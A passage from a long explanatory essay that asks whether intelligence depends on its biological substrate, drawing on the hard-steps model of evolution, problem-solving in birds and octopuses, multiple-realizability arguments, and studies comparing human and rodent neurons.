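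The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains the consequences with an example. Someone has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, but the person has only one hour, and you hear only about the attempts that succeed. In Hanson's example of a successful attempt, the locks take roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The times for the two easiest locks stand out, but the other three are similar, even though the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third. Replacing the hardest lock with one that takes a million years on average would make almost no difference to the times in successful attempts.

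The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose n hard steps have to happen in order within a habitable period T, and step i has a small, constant chance λi of happening per unit of time. The probability that all of them happen in time is approximately

λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × T^n / n!

Making a step harder reduces the probability of every possible timetable by the same factor. All timetables therefore remain equally likely among planets where every step happens in time, and the steps are evenly spaced on average. Step m happens at an average time of mT/(n + 1), which leaves an average of T/(n + 1) after the last step.

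The time left over therefore helps us estimate the number of hard steps. Carter originally assumed that the Earth would be habitable for 10 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. Later research cut this to five or six billion, so that we appeared about 80% of the way through, and the best fit became four steps (because 4/5 is 80%). Very large numbers of steps fit badly, because the probability that the last of n steps happens in the first 80% of the period is 0.8^n, which is 21% for seven steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So if our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, it was a few times rather than hundreds.

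Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reversed the calculation by fixing the number of transitions and using their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. One version has three transitions: life, by 3.8 billion years ago; eukaryotes, the group with complex cells that includes all animals and plants, by 1.8 billion years ago; and human intelligence, roughly now. Before taking the dates into account, they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely for each average time, between about the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^10 billion years.

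Before the dates were included, the model gave a 27% probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance of evolving on a planet like Earth while it remains habitable. Including the dates lowered that probability to 0.2%. The model then also gave a probability of about 70% that the chance is below 1 in 10^24, which is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

The dates count strongly against very fast transitions, but they can't distinguish slow transitions from astronomically slow ones. Given that we exist, every transition must have happened in time, so both kinds would leave similar dates. Astronomically slow transitions come out as likely because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat such times as likely from the start. They acknowledge this and calculate how much their starting assumptions would have to change. To get even a 10% probability that intelligence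 has a better than 10% chance of evolving, they would have to assume that no transition takes more than about 40 billion years on average, a limit they consider unrealistically low. They also accept that SIA, if correct, would greatly undermine their result.

### Did the planet cause the delay?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question Carter's starting point. Carter found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if intelligence evolves easily. Geologists know of several possible reasons, and the best known is a lack of oxygen. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, roughly 9% of the Earth's history. Eukaryotes and early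 animals needed some oxygen too, though much less. On this view, we came late because photosynthesis and geology took billions of years to make the planet habitable for us, so our arrival need not have been unlikely.

The hard-steps model also draws support from events that seem to have happened only once, as we would expect of very improbable events. Lists of candidates usually include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and humans. But an event can seem unique without having been improbable. The first lineage to evolve a trait may have used up the opportunity and shut out later ones. Other lineages may also have evolved the trait and then died out without leaving recognizable remains.

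An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily this could happen. Biologists widely believed that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part of the cell, more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* seems to have done the same with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that it had happened twice. Mills and colleagues suggest that human intelligence may be unique for a similar reason. Something like it may have evolved in several related species, such as the Neanderthals, whom our ancestors may have driven to extinction.

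They don't claim to have refuted Carter. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a model in which two late transitions, including the one to intelligence, couldn't happen until conditions allowed. This made fast transitions more probable, but the model still gave over 60% probability to rates so slow that intelligence had less than 1 chance in 10^12 of evolving. The 60% figure again depends heavily on how much probability the model initially gave to extremely slow transitions.

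Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, offers a compromise by adding waiting periods to Carter's model, during which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. With 1.5 billion years of waiting in total, the best fit drops from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson's main candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and the combination of traits that separates us from our closest relatives. He includes humans because he sees no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post replying to Mills and colleagues, Hanson similarly finds that about three to nine hard steps explain most of the history, or fewer if delays took up some of the time.

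Telescopes may eventually settle part of this disagreement. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson thinks we will almost certainly not find a planet with life and such an atmosphere, though he warns that oxygen can also form without life.

### Where the difficulty lies

For engineers, the number of hard steps matters less than when they occurred. The origins of life and of eukaryotes may each have taken enormous luck, but engineers don't need to repeat them to build AI. Several hard steps between apes and humans would be a bigger obstacle, but the model makes that very unlikely. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last was human intelligence. The other three could have occurred at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them occurred in the six million years since our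 ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contains at most one hard step. If it contains none, Shulman suggests in his slides, AI may advance from chimpanzee level to human level with little warning.

Neurons are a harder case. Shulman and Bostrom write that nervous systems evolved only once, so the selection effect could be hiding extraordinary luck in the design of the first neurons. Our distant ancestors may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to enlarge. Computer models of single neurons had predicted their behaviour impressively well, but the models could still be missing something subtle.

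Evolutionary difficulty would bear most directly on substrate if the neuron was a hard step. That would mean that random mutation rarely leads to such a cell, but not that only such a cell can do the job, because evolution never produced transistors to compare it with. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission among the things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern people, and we produce all of them without living tissue.

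How hard intelligence was to evolve affects how engineers should try to build it and how soon they can expect to succeed. If it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, a genetic algorithm that searched as blindly as evolution did would need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Engineers would then have to rely on something evolution lacked, such as a theory of how intelligence works or a finished brain to study. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, they have better reason to expect early success, perhaps even with methods that require little understanding. Still, intelligence might be impossible in transistors even if it evolves easily in cells, or straightforward to build from transistors even if it almost never evolves.

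## Have differently organised brains arrived at similar intelligence?

Some animals solve hard problems with brains laid out very differently from ours. If their abilities resemble those of apes, then at least some of apes' intelligence doesn't depend on the mammalian arrangement of neurons. Most of the evidence comes from crows and parrots. Octopuses are much more distantly related to us than birds are. Comb jellies may have evolved neurons separately from all other animals, but they aren't considered intelligent.

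### Crows and parrots

Wild New Caledonian crows use sticks to get at insects. For *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues put food in a box where only a long stick could reach it, and gave eight crows rods and tubes that were all too short. The pieces could fit together, but nobody showed the birds how. Four of the crows joined pieces and used them to get the food, and whether they did so depended on how far away the food was. One of them built tools out of three and four pieces. Researchers had previously seen only humans and a few captive great apes make tools this way. The experimenters argue that the crows weren't just repeating actions that had earned them food before, but they could not identify the mental process responsible.

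In *Explorative learning and functional inferences on a five-step means-means-end problem in Goffin's cockatoos*, Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013) gave ten Goffin's cockatoos a harder mechanical problem. A nut lay in a box behind five different locks, each blocking the next. One bird opened them all without help within five sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five more succeeded after watching a trained bird or practising with the locks added one at a time. The experimenters then changed the order of the locks, removed some or made them useless. The birds mostly adjusted, which suggests they had learned something about how the locks affected one another, not just a sequence of movements.

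Researchers usually choose tasks that suit the species, so a single experiment can make an animal look more intelligent than it is. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* adapted a broad set of tests designed for primates and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens. By four months old, the ravens performed about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of quantity, causality, communication and social learning, though not on spatial tasks. Eight hand-raised birds are a small and unusual sample, but the results don't depend on a single task chosen to suit them.

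Birds do all this without a layered cortex like ours. In mammals, the cortex grows from the pallium, the upper part of the embryonic forebrain. Most of a bird's pallium instead forms clusters of cells called nuclei. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* notes that because birds lack these layers, people once thought them incapable of the finer mental skills of mammals.

One cluster near the back, the nidopallium caudolaterale, does work similar to that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, according to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. *Abstract rule neurons in the endbrain support intelligent behaviour in corvid songbirds* (Veit and Nieder, 2013) reports recordings from single neurons there. A crow saw a picture, then was given a cue, either a sight or a sound, telling it whether to choose the same picture or a different one. Many of the neurons fired according to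 which rule applied, regardless of the picture or the type of cue. This signal was weaker when the crow was about to make a mistake. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys do much the same.

Small brains can also contain many neurons. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted the neurons of 28 bird species by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. *Bird brains* reports that the songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw's pallium has 1.9 billion, slightly more than the cortex of a rhesus macaque, whose brain is four times as heavy.

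Birds also distribute their neurons differently from mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the same counts to calculate that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Crows and parrots therefore differ from monkeys much more in architecture than in scale. They are evidence that this kind of problem-solving does not require a layered cortex, but not that an animal could do it with few neurons.

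### What birds and mammals inherited

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Similarities between their brains could be inherited from that animal or result from convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits. Researchers tried to distinguish the inherited similarities from the convergent ones in three papers published in *Science* in February 2025. All three studies used chickens, which aren't known for problem-solving, so the results describe the general plan of a bird's brain and not what distinguishes crows.

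In the preprint *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) measured which genes were active in about 92,000 cells from adult chickens. Because cells of the same type use similar genes, the researchers could group the cells into types and look for counterparts in mice and lizards. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) compared enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help determine which genes a cell uses. They trained artificial neural networks to recognise cell types from this DNA in humans, mice and chickens, and tested whether a network trained on one species could identify cell types in another.

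Both found that inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, have clear counterparts in birds and mammals. Excitatory neurons, which make others more likely to fire and carry most long-distance signals, have changed much more.

The third paper, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, examined how the circuits form. Birds, reptiles and mammals all process sensory information in the pallium through a chain of three kinds of excitatory neuron. The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, and passes them to the second, which combines information. The third kind sends the result out of the pallium. Anatomists have long disagreed about whether all three groups of animals inherited this chain from a common ancestor.

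To find out when each kind of neuron forms, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues injected chick and gecko embryos at different ages with a chemical that cells take up when they are about to divide, which marks the neurons formed at that time. In the chick's main circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. In a second bird circuit, all three kinds of neuron form over the same period. The main bird circuit also grows from a part of the embryonic pallium that in mammals mostly becomes the cortex that processes smells and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. They conclude that the circuits evolved separately in birds and mammals and ended up alike.

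| Part of the pallium | Birds compared with mammals | Probable history |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory neurons | Counterparts for nearly all types | Inherited |
| Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory | Clear counterparts for the main types | Inherited |
| One type of neuron in the mesopallium, a region unique to birds | Close match to the claustrum, a thin sheet near the mammalian cortex | Inherited |
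| Most other excitatory neurons | Partial or weak matches | Largely diverged |
| Three-part sensory circuits | Similar connections, but different timing and embryonic origin | Convergent, according to Rueda-Alaña and colleagues |

The last row depends on Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' assumption that two species that inherited the same circuit would still build it in the same order and from the same part of the embryo, as they do with the circuits of the cerebellum. They acknowledge that other researchers count cells with equivalent gene activity as inherited even if their embryonic origins differ. Hecker and colleagues found that the control DNA of upper-layer neurons in the mammalian cortex most resembles that of neurons in two large bird regions, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, while that of deep-layer neurons most resembles that of neurons in the mesopallium. This result doesn't fit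 existing accounts of how the regions correspond. A recent paper on reptile brains, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, describes a long-standing debate over the correspondences across vertebrates.

Convergence also seems to happen within a single bird's brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium grow from different parts of the embryo and contain mostly different cells until shortly before hatching. In adult chickens, however, Zaremba and colleagues could barely distinguish several cell types in one region from those in the other by gene activity. They suggest that the increase in sensory input after hatching makes cells with similar functions alike.

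Crow and human brains thus evolved only partly independently. Their common ancestors already had neurons, synapses, a hippocampus and most kinds of inhibitory cell. The two lineages then seem to have separately evolved a way of connecting these parts into circuits that support complicated behaviour.

### Octopuses

Octopuses last shared an ancestor with us more than half a billion years ago, and it was probably something like a small worm. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. Its central brain surrounds its oesophagus.

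In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or by touch. The arm still reached out almost exactly as an intact one does. The brain evidently doesn't have to work out each movement in detail, because the arm's own neural circuits can do this. But the arms aren't fully independent of the brain. In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) trained octopuses to guide one arm through a transparent maze to a compartment marked with a visual signal, which required them to direct the arm using what they saw.

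Octopuses can also adjust when a task changes. For *Pull or Push?* (2016), Richter, Hochner and Kuba taught seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container of food, then placed it behind a clear partition with a tight hole. To get the container through, the octopuses had to pull it and also either let go or push. The researchers later turned the container round, replaced the partition with an opaque one and finally presented the container at random angles. The octopuses slowed down after each change but soon recovered, and all seven passed every stage.

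This is good evidence of flexible learning but weaker evidence of reasoning, because the octopuses could have solved the puzzle by trying many movements and remembering which helped. Some species also carry coconut shells across the seabed and later hide in them. This could show planning, but hermit crabs carry their shelters too. Schnell, Amodio and colleagues (2021) caution in *How intelligent is a cephalopod?* that many recent claims about planning and causal reasoning in octopuses and their relatives rest largely on anecdotes. No test results comparable to the ravens' yet support a claim that octopuses match apes.

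### Did neurons evolve twice?

Birds and octopuses inherited neurons from the same ancestor as we did, but comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals not closely related to jellyfish, may not have. Moroz and colleagues (2014) argued in *The ctenophore genome and the evolutionary origins of neural systems* that comb jellies evolved their nervous system independently. The comb jelly whose genome they sequenced lacked many of the genes that other animals use to build neurons and to make signalling chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine.

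Burkhardt and colleagues (2023) found that the neurons in the net beneath a young comb jelly's skin were fused inside one continuous membrane (*Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*). A signal can therefore travel through this net without crossing synapses, although comb jellies do have synapses elsewhere.

Whether neurons evolved twice depends partly on which animals branched off first. Sponges have no neurons. If comb jellies (ctenophores) branched off before sponges, either neurons evolved twice or sponges' ancestors had them and lost them. If sponges branched off first, neurons could have evolved once, in the common ancestor of comb jellies and the remaining animals. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz et al., 2023) compares which genes sit together on chromosomes. Comb jellies and single-celled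 relatives of animals share some old groupings that have broken up and mixed in sponges and other animals, which suggests that comb jellies branched off first. But *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree* (Steenwyk and King, 2025) analyses the gene sequences themselves and concludes that sponges did.

Even knowing the order wouldn't tell us how many times neurons evolved. Lineages can lose genes, so the ancestors of comb jellies may have had the genes that comb jellies lack, and some biologists see shared signalling molecules as a sign of a single origin. If neurons did evolve twice, their evolution is less likely to have been one of the hard steps towards intelligence. But comb jellies aren't an example of similar intelligence, because their nervous systems mainly coordinate swimming and feeding. Neurons that evolved separately would also still be living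 cells, so they wouldn't show that intelligence is possible on a non-living substrate.

### When do two brains do the same thing differently?

Putnam thought that nature contains many cases of multiple realization. In 1967 he gave the example of hunger, which mammals and octopuses may share although it has a different physical basis in each. One such state would refute the rival theory that mental states are brain states, and he thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one exists.

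William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that Putnam described mental states much more broadly than brain states. He counted anything that makes an animal look for food as hunger, but treated almost any anatomical difference as making two brain states different. If we describe hunger in more detail, including what the animal craves and how it finds food, human and octopus hunger are no longer clearly the same state. The brain states, in turn, may turn out to be the same if we describe them more broadly. In either case, the example no longer shows one mental state with two physical bases.

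They also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely study vision in macaques to learn about vision in people, and identify corresponding brain areas in the two species despite many small differences. If brains produced the same mental capacities in wildly different ways, this would be a poor method. The point has less force against Putnam's own example, the octopus, because macaques and people inherited their visual systems from a fairly recent common ancestor. Studying macaques would show little about how octopuses see.

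Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro propose a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems must have the same capacity but belong to different physical kinds. Their physical differences must also help give each system the capacity, not merely make one better or worse at it. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one fail this test because, although the metals differ, each corkscrew works by being rigid, a property they share.

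Experiments on ferrets show how demanding this is. In newborn ferrets, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as in normal visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less sharply than usual. Polger and Shapiro don't count this as vision realized in a new way, because the rewired area seems to support vision by having come to resemble ordinary visual cortex, and it works less well where it remains different.

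### Applying the test to birds

Crows and monkeys can both follow a rule such as "choose the picture that matches". This ability is more precise than hunger, so the comparison is less open to Bechtel and Mundale's objection. Crow and monkey brains clearly differ, but Polger and Shapiro's test depends on whether the differences affect how the brain follows the rule.

Bird brains' lack of neat layers may not matter much to their intelligence. In a mutant mouse called the reeler, the cortex has the usual types of neurons, but many are in the wrong places and the layers are badly disordered. The displaced cells still make many of the right connections, and much of the cortex's sensory processing survives. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* discusses reeler mice and birds together for this reason. If a mouse's cortex can work without neat layers, layering may be mainly a convenient way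 to pack the cells. *NSF Workshop Report*, an account of a meeting on animal intelligence, also cites evidence of columns and layer-like arrangements in birds' sensory areas, so bird brains aren't wholly disorganised.

Differences in development are even weaker evidence that the adult circuits work differently. The chick's neurons may form in a different order from the mouse's, but two factories can build the same car even if one starts with the engine and the other with the doors. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' evidence bears on whether the circuits evolved separately, not on how they work in adults.

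Other differences are better candidates. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, which defends multiple realization against Polger and Shapiro's view, points to two differences in wiring. In birds, the neurons that combine information send more feedback to other neurons in the circuit than their mammalian counterparts do. Some of the neurons that receive sensory signals also connect directly to the striatum, which helps select actions, so the signals could affect behaviour by a shorter route. The review *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* reports that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells that send many of the long connections across a mammal's cortex, and suggests that birds need more neurons to do the same computations.

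None of this yet shows that crows follow rules in a different way from monkeys. To show that, someone would have to trace how the crow's circuit produces the behaviour and find that the extra feedback or the direct connection does something essential that a monkey's brain achieves by other means. At a larger scale, bird and mammal brains look alike. The review *Connectomes* reports that the pigeon forebrain, like mammalian brains, divides into modules joined by highly connected hubs. So birds and mammals may have separately evolved much the same mechanism, with its parts arranged differently. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, that would be convergent evolution without multiple realization.

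Octopuses are a stronger candidate for multiple realization at the molecular level. Their brain has a region important for learning called the vertical lobe, where synapses strengthen after repeated activity and stay strong for hours, as they do in a mammal's hippocampus. *A learning and memory area in the octopus brain manifests a vertebrate-like long-term potentiation* (Hochner et al., 2003) reports that this strengthening doesn't require the NMDA receptor, a protein that triggers the process at many mammalian synapses. Whether this counts as multiple realization can depend on which capacity is being explained. If the capacity is strengthening synapses, the difference is relevant because the molecules help produce the strengthening. If it is learning from experience, both animals may do it the same way, by strengthening connections that have been active together.

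Even if bird and mammal brains fail Polger and Shapiro's test, that would not show that intelligence depends on its substrate. If birds and mammals did evolve the same circuit independently, perhaps any system with their abilities needs something like it, or perhaps it is only a good solution for animals that start with neurons and inherit many of the same cell types. Even if every intelligent system did need such a circuit, that would constrain its architecture, and an engineer could still try to build the circuit from other components.

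The animal evidence supports the more limited conclusion that mammalian brain architecture isn't necessary for planning a sequence of actions, following an abstract rule or making a tool for a new purpose. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* draws much the same conclusion from work on birds, but warns against inferring that animals' abilities don't differ. No crow, parrot or octopus matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, so the abilities that people have and ravens lack could still require something that only mammals have.

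## Is human brain tissue different from that of less intelligent animals?

If ordinary mammalian brain tissue isn't enough for human-level intelligence, human tissue might contain something extra. The best way to look for it would be to compare our cells with those of chimpanzees, which are among our closest living relatives. Most studies of how the cells work compare people with mice and rats instead, because recording a neuron's electrical activity requires living tissue. Researchers can get living human tissue when surgeons treating epilepsy or brain tumours have to remove healthy cortex to reach something deeper, but they have no similar supply from living apes. A difference between people and mice might be shared by all apes or all primates, in which case it wouldn't explain why people are more intelligent than chimpanzees.

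### What mammals share

Cortical neurons work in the same basic way in a mouse and a person. A neuron fires a spike by opening sodium channels, proteins that let charged sodium atoms through its membrane, and uses potassium channels to recover. Most excitatory neurons in the cortex signal with the chemical glutamate, and most inhibitory ones with the chemical GABA. The most common excitatory neuron is the pyramidal cell, which receives signals on branches called dendrites. One long branch, the apical dendrite, rises towards the surface of the brain, while shorter basal dendrites spread out around the cell body. These cells lie in layers, which researchers number from the surface down.

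*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) compares the human cortex with that of other mammals, including rodents, opossums and the platypus. Brain size, neuron number and dendrite length vary widely, and all are greater in people, as in most large-brained species. But the types of pyramidal cell, their electrical properties and the circuits they form are remarkably consistent, especially among marsupials and placental mammals.

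The proportions of the tissue's components hardly change either. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* reports that axons, the fibres that carry spikes, fill about a third of the cortex's grey matter, and dendrites fill another third. Glia, the supporting cells, fill about a ninth, as do dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit. None of these fractions changes significantly with brain size.

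Researchers can test more directly whether two species' neurons use the same parts by blocking those parts with drugs. In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025) treated rat and human neurons with a mixture that blocks sodium channels, calcium channels and one type of glutamate receptor. Signals travelling from the cell body into the dendrites slowed down in both species.

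### Larger neurons

According to the review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have dendrites three times as large as those of the same cells in rodents and macaques, and receive twice as many synapses as in rodents. Human synapses also recover three to four times faster than rodent ones after repeated use has weakened them. The macaque comparison shows that not all primates have such large dendrites, but it doesn't show whether chimpanzees do.

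Bigger neurons are also more spread out. *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* reports that the upper layers of two areas of mouse cortex contain six times as many neurons per unit volume as a comparable part of the human temporal lobe. The human cell bodies also double in cross-section between layer 2 and the bottom of layer 3, whereas the mouse's stay the same size throughout.

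Human neurons differ from mouse neurons in shape as well as size. *Of mice and men* compared 235 human pyramidal cells with 38 from mice and found that their dendrites branched differently even after all the cells were adjusted to the same total size. But this is a difference in the cells' architecture, and it provides little evidence about whether human neurons are made of anything unusual.

### Does the human membrane store less charge?

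The neuron's membrane is a better candidate for a special material. Its capacitance is the amount of electric charge it stores for each volt across it. Halving the capacitance doubles the change in voltage that a given charge produces. Biologists usually assume that every cell membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre.

Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2016), in *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*, reported about half that value in people. They adjusted computer models of six human neurons until the models reproduced the voltages recorded from the real cells, then measured five more neurons directly by pulling off a small ball of membrane with the cell's nucleus inside. Over both methods, capacitance averaged 0.49 in 11 human neurons and 0.93 in 11 mouse neurons. In a model of one human cell, about 100 synapses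 had to act together to give an even chance of a spike, compared with about 170 when the capacitance was doubled.

Oláh and colleagues later repeated the direct measurement on more cells, using rats for comparison. The neuroscientist Idan Segev worked on both studies, but they disagree:

| Method | Human capacitance (µF/cm²) | Rodent capacitance (µF/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted models, Eyal and colleagues | 0.47 (6 cells) | 1.09 (4 mouse cells) |
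| Direct measurement, Eyal and colleagues | 0.51 (5 cells) | 0.83 (7 mouse cells) |
| Fitted models, Oláh and colleagues | 0.70 (5 cells) | 1.11 (4 rat cells) |
| Direct measurement, Oláh and colleagues | 0.99 (19 cells) | 1.09 (20 rat cells) |

The rodent values are all fairly close to 1, but for human cells the same kind of direct measurement gave 0.51 in one laboratory and 0.99 in the other. In the second laboratory, the difference between species was small enough to be due to chance. A thicker membrane would store less charge, so Oláh and colleagues also measured membrane thickness with an electron microscope and found no significant difference between species.

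Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, point out that studies of human membrane capacitance conflict. They warn that samples of human tissue differ in brain region and in the patient's age, illness and medication. Until someone explains the conflict, reports of unusual capacitance are weak evidence that human brain tissue is made of unusual material. Nobody has measured this capacitance in apes or linked it to how well a person thinks.

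The newer experiments did find that signals travel faster in human dendrites, and that size explains most of the difference. In pairs of connected neurons, the shortest route from one cell body to the next was about 400 micrometres in people and 260 in rats, but the signal took about 1.1 milliseconds in both. Spikes moved along the axons at the same speed in both species, but signals in the dendrites moved toward the cell body 26% faster in people.

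To find out why, the researchers built computer models of five human and four rat neurons and gave all the membranes identical electrical properties. The human models were still faster, with an average delay of 2.45 milliseconds against 3.3 for the rat models. When the researchers attached the basal dendrites of one rat neuron to every model, the average delay became 3.42 milliseconds in the human models and 3.2 in the rat models, so the human models were no longer faster. Large basal dendrites draw current away from the cell body, which speeds up signals arriving from the apical dendrite. The extra speed therefore seems to come mostly from the cell's shape and size, and it roughly makes up for the longer distances in a large cortex.

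### A dendrite that can compute exclusive-or

Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a difference that is harder to attribute to size. They placed one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on its apical dendrite, in tissue from people with epilepsy or tumours. Current injected into the dendrite often set off spikes there. These spikes depended on calcium, since a drug that blocks calcium channels stopped them and one that blocks sodium channels didn't.

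These calcium spikes were tallest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it grew stronger, whereas an ordinary spike has the same height regardless of the input's strength. In one neuron, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not. Four of the 12 cells suitable for this test fired less as this current increased.

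A single human dendrite of this kind can in principle compute exclusive-or, a logical operation whose output is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is active. Either input alone would trigger the dendrite, but both together would be too strong to trigger it. The simplest artificial neuron can't compute exclusive-or. It adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold, which must be above zero or the neuron would fire with no input. If each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together exceed it, so the neuron also fires when both are active. Artificial networks solve the problem with an extra layer of neurons.

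The exclusive-or result comes from a simulation. Gidon and colleagues gave a computer model of a human neuron two groups of 25 synapses. Either group alone produced a large calcium spike, but both together produced a small one. Nobody has observed this in a neuron in a living person. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) reports another simulation, in which the operation works when synapses are active at scattered times but fails when they all fire at once. It worked in models of three differently shaped human neurons without retuning, which suggests that it depends more on the calcium current than on the cell's shape.

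It is unclear whether the current is unique to people. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, states that the corresponding rat neurons lack it. But Matthew Larkum, who led the original experiments, said in a news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species. People might be unusually complex, or rodents unusually simple. Fişek and Häusser note that the human spikes resemble calcium spikes in the rodent cerebellum but differ in some important ways.

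Other recordings make human dendrites look more ordinary. *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports dendritic spikes that depend on sodium channels in both people and rats. According to the paper's highlights, which appear in Neuroscience News' *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function*, the neurons' electrical properties are conserved between the two species, and the human cells have greater computational capacity because their dendrites are larger.

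Some differences go the other way. *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation* (Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues, 2022) found that another kind of dendritic spike is less common in human neurons than in rodent ones, because human dendrites are wider. *Enhanced dendritic compartmentalization in human cortical neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2018) found that in layer 5, the far ends of dendrites are more electrically isolated from the cell body in humans than in rats. Fişek and Häusser add that these human dendrites are less excitable, although their isolation might allow them to carry out more independent computations.

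Even if only human neurons can compute exclusive-or in a single dendrite, other brains can compute it with several cells. The crows that switched between choosing the same picture and choosing a different one had to solve this kind of problem, because a picture was correct if it matched and the rule was "same", or if it didn't match and the rule was "different". No simple sum of the two facts gives the right answer. The human dendrite may let a brain do more with each neuron, but it doesn't add an operation that other brains lack.

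### Ion channels in ten mammals

*Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues, 2021) is the most extensive comparison of electrical properties. It covers ten species, including macaques and marmosets but no apes besides humans. According to *Beyond scaling*, which summarises the results, the human brain, the largest of the ten, is 14,000 times the size of the smallest, the Etruscan shrew's.

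Larger neurons have less surface for their volume. If a dendrite is a cylinder with diameter *d*, its side has an area of 4/*d* per unit of volume, so doubling the diameter halves the membrane per unit of volume. A species with dendrites twice as thick could compensate by packing twice as many ion channels into each patch of membrane. The researchers found this kind of compensation in nine of the ten species. The channels' total capacity to carry current per unit volume of cortex was about the same in a shrew as in a macaque.

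Humans were the exception. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of epilepsy research in mice, puts the human value at about a quarter of what the trend in other mammals predicts. The size of human neurons can't explain this, because the trend already takes size into account. The low value is probably the best evidence that human neurons differ from the usual mammalian pattern, and it is more informative than a comparison with mice alone because the data included two monkeys. However, chimpanzee neurons might differ in the same way, and no experiment has connected the low value with intelligence.

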